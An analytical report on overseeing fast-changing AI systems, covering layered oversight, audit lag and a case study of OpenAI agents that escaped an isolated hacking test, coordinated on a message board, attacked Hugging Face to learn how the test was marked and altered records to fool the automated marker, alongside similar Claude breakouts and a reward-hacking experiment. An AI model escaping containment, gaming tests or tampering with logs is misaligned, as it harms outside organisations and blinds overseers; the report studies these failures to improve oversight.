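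The approach also draws on game theory. When the same two parties meet repeatedly, each can reward the other for cooperating and punish it for not cooperating, so both may do better than they would in a single inspection. But Ayres and Braithwaite also thought companies have mixed motives. Some obey the law because they think it is right, and treating them as likely cheats can destroy that goodwill. Bova and colleagues raise a similar concern about bounties, because many advocates of AI safety work inside AI companies and a hostile regulator could lose them as allies.

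The EU's powers over frontier AI range roughly from mild to severe. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has used only the mildest, requests for information. That would be a sensible start if developers believed the Commission would go further when necessary, but the Credit Suisse case shows that a regulator may never use its strongest powers. California has few formal steps between talking to a developer and suing it.

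Responsive regulation works better than the inspection game when neither the developer nor the regulator understands what an AI system did. If a developer reports that its agents behaved in a way it cannot explain, the regulator can help investigate before deciding whether anyone did wrong. Under a system that rewards inspectors for finding violations, the developer would have a reason to keep quiet. But the regulator needs to distinguish a company that failed to notice an incident from one that hid it, because persuasion suits the first and may only give the second more time.

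Gradual escalation is weakest when one failure could be catastrophic, because it relies on the regulator seeing how a company responds to a warning and having another chance to act. It can work for late reports and skipped tests, which recur and do limited harm. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator may need to be able to impose its strongest sanctions immediately.

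## Do more layers of oversight make failures less likely?

The inspection game has only one auditor, but a developer's own safety team, an outside evaluator and a regulator may all check the same AI system. The protection from each extra check shrinks quickly if the overseers fail for the same reasons, and it can disappear if each relies on the others.

### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose three layers check Larch, the fictional model, and each misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of serious faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, and a single layer would let through 25 times as many.

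In practice, all three layers may depend on the developer's evidence. Suppose gaps in that evidence hide 10% of faults from all of them. If each layer still misses 20% of faults overall, it misses about 11% of the visible ones. Together, the three layers then miss 10.1% of faults, which is the hidden 10% plus a tiny share that each layer overlooks independently. A fourth layer using the same evidence would lower the total only to 10.01%. Better evidence would help much more. If only 5% of faults were hidden, the three layers would together miss 5.4%, even if each still missed 20% by itself.

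Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to overlook because each overseer catches 80% of faults in both examples, so assessing them one at a time would not show whether they all miss the same ones.

Layers can also weaken one another. If each of three layers makes less effort because it relies on the other two, and so misses 60% of faults, the three together miss 21.6%, which is slightly more than the 20% that one diligent layer would miss at a lower cost.

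Noticing a fault is also only the first of four steps. Someone then has to understand what it means and tell a person with the power to act, and that person has to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the layer stops only 41% of faults. A layer with competent people at every step can therefore do about as badly as the careless one above.

### Sagan's argument about guards

After the September 11 attacks, American officials quickly moved to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

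A common-mode error defeats several protections at once. Don Norman's commentary *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner in 1989, when debris from one broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems. Extra protection can also introduce a new danger, since a guard may be working for the thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of doing so, a team of ten has a 9.6% chance of including at least one who is.

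Social shirking means that each guard makes less effort because they assume another will check the door, as in the 60% example. Overcompensation means taking more risks because the protection seems strong. With three independent layers, Larch's developer would have to run more than 25 times as many dangerous experiments to cancel out their benefit over a single layer. If a common cause hid 10% of faults, twice as many would be enough.

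In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside the article, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect one another's performance. He added that the problem arises in almost any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to safety-critical work.

Sagan's argument is mainly theoretical and cannot show how often extra guards do more harm than good, but it does suggest when extra layers of AI oversight would help. The layers should have different information, so that an evaluator's own tests can reveal what the developer's records leave out. They should have different incentives, so that at least one overseer gains nothing from dismissing a warning. They also need clear duties, because someone who must act on an alert by a deadline cannot assume that a colleague will do it.

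### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good case for checking these conditions, because the public record shows what several overseers knew at each stage. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability in a research environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The table relies mainly on OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Its last row draws on an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

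| Date | Who noticed what | What they understood | Whom they told | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Not the wider significance | Not reported | No action reported |
| **June 27** | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders to unusual network activity | Agents in a hacking test were behind it and had set up a message board | Apparently not the leaders of incident response | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
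| **July 5–7** | Responders investigated after agents' activity crashed a shared service | Agents had taken control of the service; leaders were unaware of the message board | The maker of the software | Rebuilt the service, tightened access and restarted hacking tests |
| **July 16–17** | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that had ended on July 13 | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | The public and law enforcement | OpenAI asked whether the breach had affected its own data |
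| **July 19–21** | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to new suspicious activity | On July 20, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI stopped the test and began to remove the agents' access |
| **August 26** | METR and Redwood staff published their findings | About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack | The public | They could not order any changes |

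OpenAI took about eight weeks after first sighting the problem to connect it to Hugging Face. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the attack began. Responders correctly traced the alert to the hacking test, so they partly understood the problem, but nobody stopped it.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The responders faced a difficult judgement, because a hacking test is meant to produce hacking and an alarm from one may seem less urgent than the same alarm from another part of the company.

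By July 5, the case for stopping was stronger because responders knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service. They repaired the service and closed the weaknesses they had found, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary intruder. But the agents that resumed testing on July 7 still had the same reasons to cheat, and by the next day they had found another way to reach the internet and set up a new message board.

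Information from outside finally connected the two investigations. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found traces of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and Hugging Face, as the victim, had a strong reason to find out who was responsible.

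This supports having overseers with different information and incentives. But Hugging Face discovered the attack as its victim, so this check came too late to prevent the harm.

### How the layers failed together

A 40-member scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident in September. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding of "failures in several layers at once", namely network isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring and the response to alerts.

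These failures were not independent. OpenAI had put each agent in its own closed environment, so in theory it had thousands of separate barriers. But many of the environments relied on the same service, and once agents could communicate, they shared what they learned, so a weakness that one agent found weakened the barriers around many others. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

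The incident also resembles overcompensation. OpenAI ran these tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a sensible way to test, and evaluators often ask for it, but it makes safety depend heavily on isolation. The company's system for monitoring agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests either.

OpenAI says that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. Küsters is more sceptical, arguing in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one agent's record is very different from raising a useful alarm across millions of records.

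The evidence of shirking is weaker. The public record does not show whether the on-call staff left the test running in June because they trusted the isolation, expected another team to follow up, or misjudged the danger. OpenAI later promised to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and who may stop an activity, which suggests that duties had been unclear.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's board knew. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had formally asked the company to delay models twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. Without staff, it would depend even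 more on executives for information.

The outside layers shared a different weakness in that they concentrated on models that companies planned to release. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before the second warning. That model played a part in the attack, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of it. A pre-release check would have had no reason to examine the internal model. Küsters argues that the AI Act's exemption for testing probably also puts the incident outside the EU's reporting rules. If an evaluator and a regulator both start work at release, adding a second evaluator at that stage doesn't make earlier failures less likely.

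### One set of records

OpenAI, METR, Redwood and the UN panel all published accounts of the incident. Much of the evidence in these accounts came from the same source, so they were not fully independent layers of scrutiny.

OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' activity and drew on their analysis for its own report. But the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from July 7 to July 13. Their work therefore largely or wholly excluded the first sighting in May, the decision not to stop the test in June and the company's internal response, and the public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

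The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* draws the same distinction between METR's brief review and a full investigation of root causes. METR had been open about that limit. The review was still useful for preventing a repeat, because it established how the agents cooperated and what they were trying to achieve. For example, METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked, and less to steal the answers.

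The agents had also tampered with the evidence to hide their cheating from the automated marker. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. In the cases the researchers examined, the agents wrote about deceiving the marker but never about deceiving people. Even so, if safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators all read the same logs, an AI system that changed those logs could hide its behaviour from all of them at once, as in the earlier example of a common cause. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

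The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the announcement of its brief, that ending the July incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. It doubted that layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity would be enough without adaptation, since AI systems might come to understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel said it was not predicting a severe loss of control. Its warning about future systems is less certain than its account of what went wrong in July, because the warning rests on one incident and wider research.

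### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own models' evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic therefore already had the evidence but had not recognised it. Spot checks would probably not have helped. If each incident appeared in only one record, a random sample of 1,000 records would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of the four. Automated searches can cover every record, but someone has to decide what to search for, and OpenAI's disclosure gave other developers a good idea of that.

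Judging by the order of events, one company's disclosure probably led another to discover its own problem. If so, incident reporting alerted one developer to a kind of failure that another had already seen, which an extra auditor at either company might not have done. A fourth incident was added late, so the first count from such a search may be incomplete.

### Breaches during outside testing

Two outside evaluators had incidents of their own that summer. OpenAI (2026) described both on August 4.

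The UK AI Security Institute began a test on July 25, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, and it switched off the models' filters against hacking. It told them which simulated systems to leave alone but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. In 19 cases, models took actions outside the test's boundaries, including using real accounts and services. The institute later identified the lack of instructions about internet use as a possible cause. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

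The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of the alert, then told OpenAI on August 3. This response was very different from OpenAI's on June 27, although the institute did not notice the activity until the test had been running for three days. The institute ran the test, monitored it and had the authority to end it, so it did not have to persuade another organisation to act.

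The other evaluator, the security company Irregular, had meant to keep its test offline and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, which a model attacked, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 and paused the evaluations. Other developers' models had caused related incidents in the same environment, so a weakness at one evaluator affected checks on several companies.

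In these cases, the check itself created the danger, like the extra guard who might help the thieves. If each of 30 high-risk tests had a 1% chance of affecting a real system, the chance of at least one breach would be 26%. Regulators that require more outside testing may therefore also need rules for how evaluators isolate and monitor the models. The tests may still be worth the risk if they reveal dangers that would otherwise reach the public. But when two evaluators run nearly the same test, the second test adds risk without much new information.

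### What developers changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible for the attack. It had reported two days earlier that everything running on that family of models had been shut down, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version. Even with the authority to stop a model, a company can't fully do so unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

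Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI then paused some training and testing of its next major model, Astra, announced on August 18 that it was taking steps to slow training, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to its preliminary finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The attack clearly contributed, but the evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI would have slowed down because of the attack alone.

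Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for updating its safety framework after a serious incident rather than before it. The criticism is fair because the framework is meant to set rules in advance. Revising rules after a failure is still better than leaving them unchanged, and aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents.

OpenAI's most useful change may be to make pausing the default response to a serious alert. Under its new plan, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

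This rule gives people a clearer duty, but if false alarms are common, researchers who lose several hours of work each week to mistaken pauses may press for a less sensitive alarm. The rule also depends on monitoring that METR and Redwood staff defeated in new ways when they tested it in October.

Kahn (2026) noted on September 1, in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some of its training. By then Anthropic knew of both its own incidents and OpenAI's, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

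### How disclosures spread between layers

Some organisations clearly acted on what another had disclosed. The British institute reported its findings to OpenAI on August 3, and OpenAI published them the next day. After that incident and Irregular's, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests. The UN panel devoted its first brief to the Hugging Face attack.

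Hugging Face's announcement probably did not start the investigation that led OpenAI to discover that its models were responsible for the break-in. As Not For Private Gain stresses, OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had gone public. But the investigation began with an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring on July 19, which OpenAI did not at first connect with the break-in. Hugging Face's information helped OpenAI identify the victim.

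METR published proposals on July 28 for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The next day, in an update to OpenAI (2026), the company announced that it was working with METR and Redwood. They had presumably been talking already, so the proposals may not be why OpenAI invited METR. The promises of embedded evaluators came in September, during a wider argument about the pace of AI development, and their timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted them.

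Public authorities mostly became involved after the disclosures. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists an investigation by the state of Alabama. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the attack and similar risks across the industry. In November, the European Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI.

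Through these inquiries, a court or a regulator with the right powers can demand records from May and June and ask the people on call why they let the test continue, which METR and Redwood could not do. But once a lawsuit begins, lawyers may advise staff to say less, which would make it harder for outside researchers to learn from the incident. Officials who want both accountability and early warnings may have to pursue them separately, as aviation does by keeping accident investigators apart from the bodies that impose penalties.

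## How does the speed of system revision affect each layer?

The outside investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack explained a past event, so it was useful even though it came a month after OpenAI stopped the model most responsible. An auditor who vouches for a system still in use has a harder task, because the developer may change the system before anyone reads the report. How far a finding still applies depends on what the developer changed.

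### Five kinds of revision

A material revision is a change large enough that an earlier audit finding may no longer hold. The table shows who normally learns of each kind of material revision and which findings tend to remain valid after it.

| Revision | Who normally learns of it | Findings it can overturn | Findings likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New model** | The developer first; most outsiders at release | Nearly everything about what the model can do and how it behaves | How the company makes decisions and keeps records |
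| **New checkpoint** (the same model after more training) | The developer; outsiders only if they work inside the company or it tells them | Test scores and judgements about the model's aims | Whether access controls work |
| **Changed safeguards** | The developer; users may notice more or fewer refusals | Whether filters and monitoring stop misuse | What the model can do without safeguards |
| **Changed tools or instructions** | The developer, and business customers who make such changes themselves | What the whole product can do | What the model can do without tools |
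| **New internal use** | The developer, and sometimes only one team | Who could be harmed, and whether monitoring covers the work | Scores on the tests already run |

Extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but outsiders can easily overlook a new checkpoint because the model may keep its name. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of closed test environments, attack other companies' systems and rewrite its own reward. Anthropic did not see comparably dangerous behaviour in the same model before this training. If an auditor had correctly cleared the earlier checkpoint, that finding would not have held for the later one.

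A new internal use is even harder for outsiders to notice, since no customer sees it. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms of Anthropic thezvi lists, objects that the compliance framework supplementing the company's main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Embedded evaluators could learn of such uses as they begin. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

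Findings about decision procedures usually last longest. If an auditor establishes that the developer of Larch, the fictional model, always shows test results to the executive who approves a launch, that finding could still hold several models later. But companies revise procedures too. Within six months of replacing its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic changed its rules on which dates a risk report covers.

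A finding that a model can do something dangerous also tends to stay valid longer than a finding that it can't, because newer models are usually more capable. If the July version of Larch can carry out a cyberattack, the September version probably can too, but if the July version failed, the September version may still succeed.

### Less time for internal tests

The developer knows about every revision first but may have little time to test one version before starting work on the next. Rodriguez argues that when AI speeds up research, each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build its successor.

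Suppose Larch's developer takes 120 days to build a new version and 30 days to test it. If AI halves only the building time, testing grows from a fifth of the cycle to a third. Managers looking to save more time will then pay more attention to testing. AI can speed up some tests too, but testing whether Larch behaves well over a week of unattended work may still take a week. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that any company has cut its testing time.

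Rapid progress can also make tests useless. By February, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, according to METR, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported the results when it released the model that month, so the three months were over or nearly over when METR published its review of the argument on May 8. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, notes that by then the models had also reached the top of the company's best task-based tests of automated research.

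### A simple model of expiry

Outside auditors also face audit lag, the time between the state of the system they examined and the publication of their result. A simple model can show how this lag combines with the frequency of audits. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any company.

Suppose material revisions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The chance that none has arrived after *t* days is e^(−λt), and a finding stays true for 1/λ days on average. The audit lag is *L* days, a new audit starts every *P* days, and people rely on each report until the next one appears.

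A report is therefore *L* days old when it comes out and *L* + *P* days old when the next one replaces it. Averaging the chance of no revision over that period gives the share of time for which the report in use is still true:

e^(−λL) × (1 − e^(−λP)) / (λP)

The table gives the results for annual audits (*P* = 365) and quarterly audits (*P* = 90). The last row gives the limit as audits become more frequent.

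| | A revision every 60 days on average | A revision every 180 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits, 30-day lag | 10% | 36% |
| Quarterly audits, 30-day lag | 31% | 67% |
| Annual audits, no lag | 16% | 43% |
| Quarterly audits, no lag | 52% | 79% |
| Constant audits, 30-day lag | 61% | 85% |

Shortening the lag between an audit and its report makes the report more likely to be accurate when it is published, while auditing more often reduces the time before a new report replaces it. If revisions arrive every 60 days on average and the lag is 30 days, 39% of reports are already out of date at publication, however often audits take place. With annual audits, eliminating the lag would raise the share of time that the latest report describes the current system only from 10% to 16%, because each report would still be a year old before the next one replaced it.

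Auditing four times as often takes roughly four times as much work from specialists who are already scarce, but an auditor can sometimes shorten the lag just by getting documents sooner or agreeing on a faster review before publication.

Not every revision affects every finding. If only one revision in three affects what an auditor checked, a developer that revises its system every 60 days belongs in the right-hand column for that finding. An auditor of decision procedures could therefore audit much less often than an auditor of filters. The model also assumes that revisions happen at random times. If a developer held its changes until just after each audit, the reports would expire sooner than the table shows.

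A lag of 30 days is realistic for a developer's own risk report. Anthropic's August report, published on August 14, covered the models the company had on July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". Anthropic plans to publish these reports every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If systems were revised every 60 days, reports on that schedule would be accurate for between 19% and 31% of the time they were in use.

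### METR's reviews and the models that followed

Outside reviews finish later because the reviewers usually start when the developer has finished. The table lists the dates of four METR reviews of Anthropic's reports and the models that appeared in the meantime.

| Review | What METR examined | Published | Lag | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage | Reports on Opus 4.6 dated February 11 and March 3 | March 12 | 29 and 9 days | Claude Mythos Preview, in training |
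| METR on automated research | The February risk report, from March 6 | May 8 | At least 63 days | Claude Mythos Preview, in limited use |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on models with the wrong goals | The August risk report, on models of July 15 | October 20 | 97 days | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal model |
| METR on automated research | The August risk report, on models of July 15 | November 5 | 113 days | The same, and another internal model |

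Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that models that led its capability index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Three of the four reviews took longer. Epoch's figure measures how soon any company overtakes the leader, not how often a single developer revises its own systems.

METR stated in a footnote that its May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been training Mythos Preview since at least February, and gave it to cybersecurity firms to patch important software while METR was working on the review. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* explains that the company held the model back from the public because attackers could have used it to find flaws in almost any program. METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was no less true in May, but it no longer covered the most capable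 model Anthropic was using.

METR took 19 days to send Anthropic a list of disagreements and another 20 to produce a first draft. It shared the final versions 13 days later and published them 11 days after that. More than a third of the 63 days came after the first draft, and faster comments and approval could have shortened that period without making the examination less thorough.

The delay also made METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 more reliable, although the model had become less important by then. Part of METR's evidence was the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field, which was weak evidence until people had used the model for months.

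Anthropic also revised its sabotage report after METR wrote its March review, so METR wrote a second version of the review. Its May review needed a second version too.

The lag was longest for the review published in November, at 113 days. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's accompanying assessment, dates the work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR therefore began 28 days into the lag and investigated for 78 days, and the review was published 7 days later. Starting on July 15, when the lag began, would have saved four weeks, while a quicker sign-off would have saved one week at most.

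During those 113 days, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, which The Indian Express calls Model 3 and Model 4. METR therefore limited its verdict to the July models and assessed October's pace of research separately. Including recent internal models in that assessment raised the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

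METR's two reviews of automated research came out six months apart. Reviews at six-month intervals with a lag of 113 days would describe a developer's current systems only about 5% of the time if the developer revised them every 60 days, and 34% of the time if it revised them every 180 days.

METR's tests of models before release have a much shorter lag. METR published a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day Anthropic launched the model. But a test of one model cannot replace the longer process of reviewing the company's whole argument about risk.

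### A fairness audit repeated after a year

METR's dates show how quickly new models arrive but not how much a finding changes between versions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured that change for a fairness audit by running the same test three times over 13 months.

In the test, a language model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same. The profiles varied the founder's name, which suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the founder's university, which was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each run used 216 profiles, 25 times apiece. Facchini tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral in September 2025, then tested the models available in September and October 2026, adding one from Anthropic.

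Only one of the four original models was still available in the same way after a year. Providers had retired two, and the service Facchini had used for the third had withdrawn it. The fourth was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers might expect to stay the same.

Over the year, the system's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured had together changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change was statistically reliable under the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of names. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the preference for elite universities was 0.38, so the drop over the year was much larger than the difference between the two recent runs.

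Every model in every run favoured founders from elite universities, but the newer models did so in different ways. DeepSeek's original model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them about €30,000 more when it invested. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have thought the bias had shrunk.

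Some results changed within weeks. Between September and October, the preference grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while three other models showed no reliable change. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who requested the older model could receive the newer one.

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models has the bias, but the evidence comes from one model and stops applying when the provider changes it. The theory came after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds did not test it independently. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced the model. Three of the four successor models were tested a year after the originals, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new model with the effect of time.

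As in the study, a system audited for safety can change while keeping its name, and a new model can have an old problem in a form that the old test misses. But the size of the changes in the study doesn't apply to safety audits, because Facchini measured an average across thousands of ordinary requests, which tends to move gradually. A safety auditor may be looking for one rare failure, which a small change to a filter could create or remove overnight. Safety auditors may also have better information than Facchini, who had only a paying customer's access, because a developer can show them its records of each version.

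### Findings that cover future versions

Auditors can try to make a finding last by stating in advance which changes to the system will not invalidate it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work out mathematically when this is possible.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 55% of women, a gap of five percentage points. The bank gives the auditor a sample of the model's decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to later. The auditor estimates the gap and looks for models in that set with the same gap. In the weaker version of the task, the auditor has to find one such model. In the stronger version, the auditor has to list all of them and no others. The bank could then switch to any model on the list without changing the result of the audit.

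An earlier method required any updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the auditor's test cases. With enough test cases, that left the bank with practically the same model. Ajarra and Basu require only that the gap stay the same, so the bank can change many individual decisions.

Both versions of the task are provably possible, within a chosen margin of error, when the set of future models is finite. If the set is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, the stronger version is impossible and the weaker version is not always possible. The number of decisions the auditor needs to see depends on how varied the permitted models are. An auditor can therefore give a longer-lasting assurance if the owner accepts limits on future changes.

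Frontier developers would find such limits hard to set. Larch's developer might not know in July that it would add a web browser in September. The method also measures a gap across typical applicants, whereas an attacker searches for the one unusual request that gets through. An update that preserves an audit's result could also preserve an unfair gap.

Safety reviewers have tried a less formal version. According to METR, Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. METR (2025) describes its own work on GPT-5 as assessing the danger from a new model "or near-future models". Extending a conclusion this way is reasonable when the assessed model falls well short of the danger point. If a serious attack required a score of 80 and Larch scored 20, a slightly better version that scored 30 would still be safe by that measure.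 But if progress becomes twice as fast, the same margin lasts half as long.

### Rules and annual audits

Laws and standards change more slowly than any audit schedule, but a general rule can stay useful for years because it doesn't describe a particular system. California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks applies to every new model without amendment. Facchini similarly points out that broadly written laws apply to a whole class of systems, while the audit evidence describes only one of them. Revising a system can therefore make the evidence of compliance obsolete even though the rule still applies.

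New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to commission a bias audit and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini found that AI providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and missed the promised notice in both cases the study could check. An employer could therefore hold a valid audit of a model it no longer uses.

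Findings from Illinois's yearly compliance audits should stay valid longer. The 10% figure for annual audits would apply to a finding that expires after 60 days, such as the result of a filter test, but a finding that the developer has a working process for approving changes might last until the company reorganises. However, an auditor who sampled the process in January would not know whether staff had skipped it in June.

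Detailed rules become outdated faster than general ones. New York's lawmakers settled the RAISE Act's definition of a critical incident before the Hugging Face attack, and the definition may not cover a similar attack.

The experts who advise governments also struggle to keep up. The first International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries backed, came out in January 2025. That October its leaders published an early update because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". They cite a finding that between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. A shorter update can keep officials informed, but legislators still need months or years to change a law.

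### When fast revision makes systems safer

Developers can reply that fast revision also lets them fix faults quickly. A developer that could change its model only once a year would have to leave a known weakness in place or withdraw the product.

Anthropic's response to its own problems supports this. ITmedia reports that when the company saw signs of cheating during the training of Mythos Preview in February, it undid three days of training. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. About a month later, on August 31, it announced that it had introduced software that detects attempts to escape a test or reach the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

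A company can repair only the faults it has found. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* cites a gap in one of the company's filters that went unnoticed for 11 months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the last of its four break-ins, in January, to an early version of Opus 4.6. The company found the case only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. By then METR had published two reviews of risks from Opus 4.6, so new evidence about an old model can also undermine an earlier finding.

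Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Searching on that scale can help find faults sooner. When faults stay hidden for months, finding them sooner matters more than repairing them quickly.

A hypothetical example shows when each effect dominates. Suppose one revision in ten introduces a serious fault, which remains until the developer finds and repairs it. The average number of faults present at any time is the number introduced per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. The table compares a slow developer with one that revises twice as often and repairs faults ten times as fast.

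| | Revises every 60 days, repairs in 30 | Revises every 30 days, repairs in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds each fault after 1 day** | 0.05 faults on average | 0.01 faults |
| **Finds each fault after 11 months** | 0.6 faults | 1.1 faults |

Fast revision makes the system safer when faults show up quickly, as a broken filter might when users report it, but more dangerous when faults stay hidden, because the developer adds new ones faster than it finds the old ones. With these numbers, the fast developer does better if it finds faults within 24 days and worse if it takes longer.

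Fast repair is also less valuable when a fault does lasting harm the first time, since a patch cannot undo a break-in. A repair is also a revision, so it needs its own check. If an auditor finds a hole in Larch's filter in July and the developer closes it in August, the finding is out of date, but somebody still has to check that the new filter works and has no new holes.

A developer sometimes has to stop changing a system to repair it properly. According to ITmedia, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks and rewards for about a month in April while it reviewed them. It found cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the training environments it was using.

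## How can oversight be designed for systems that keep changing?

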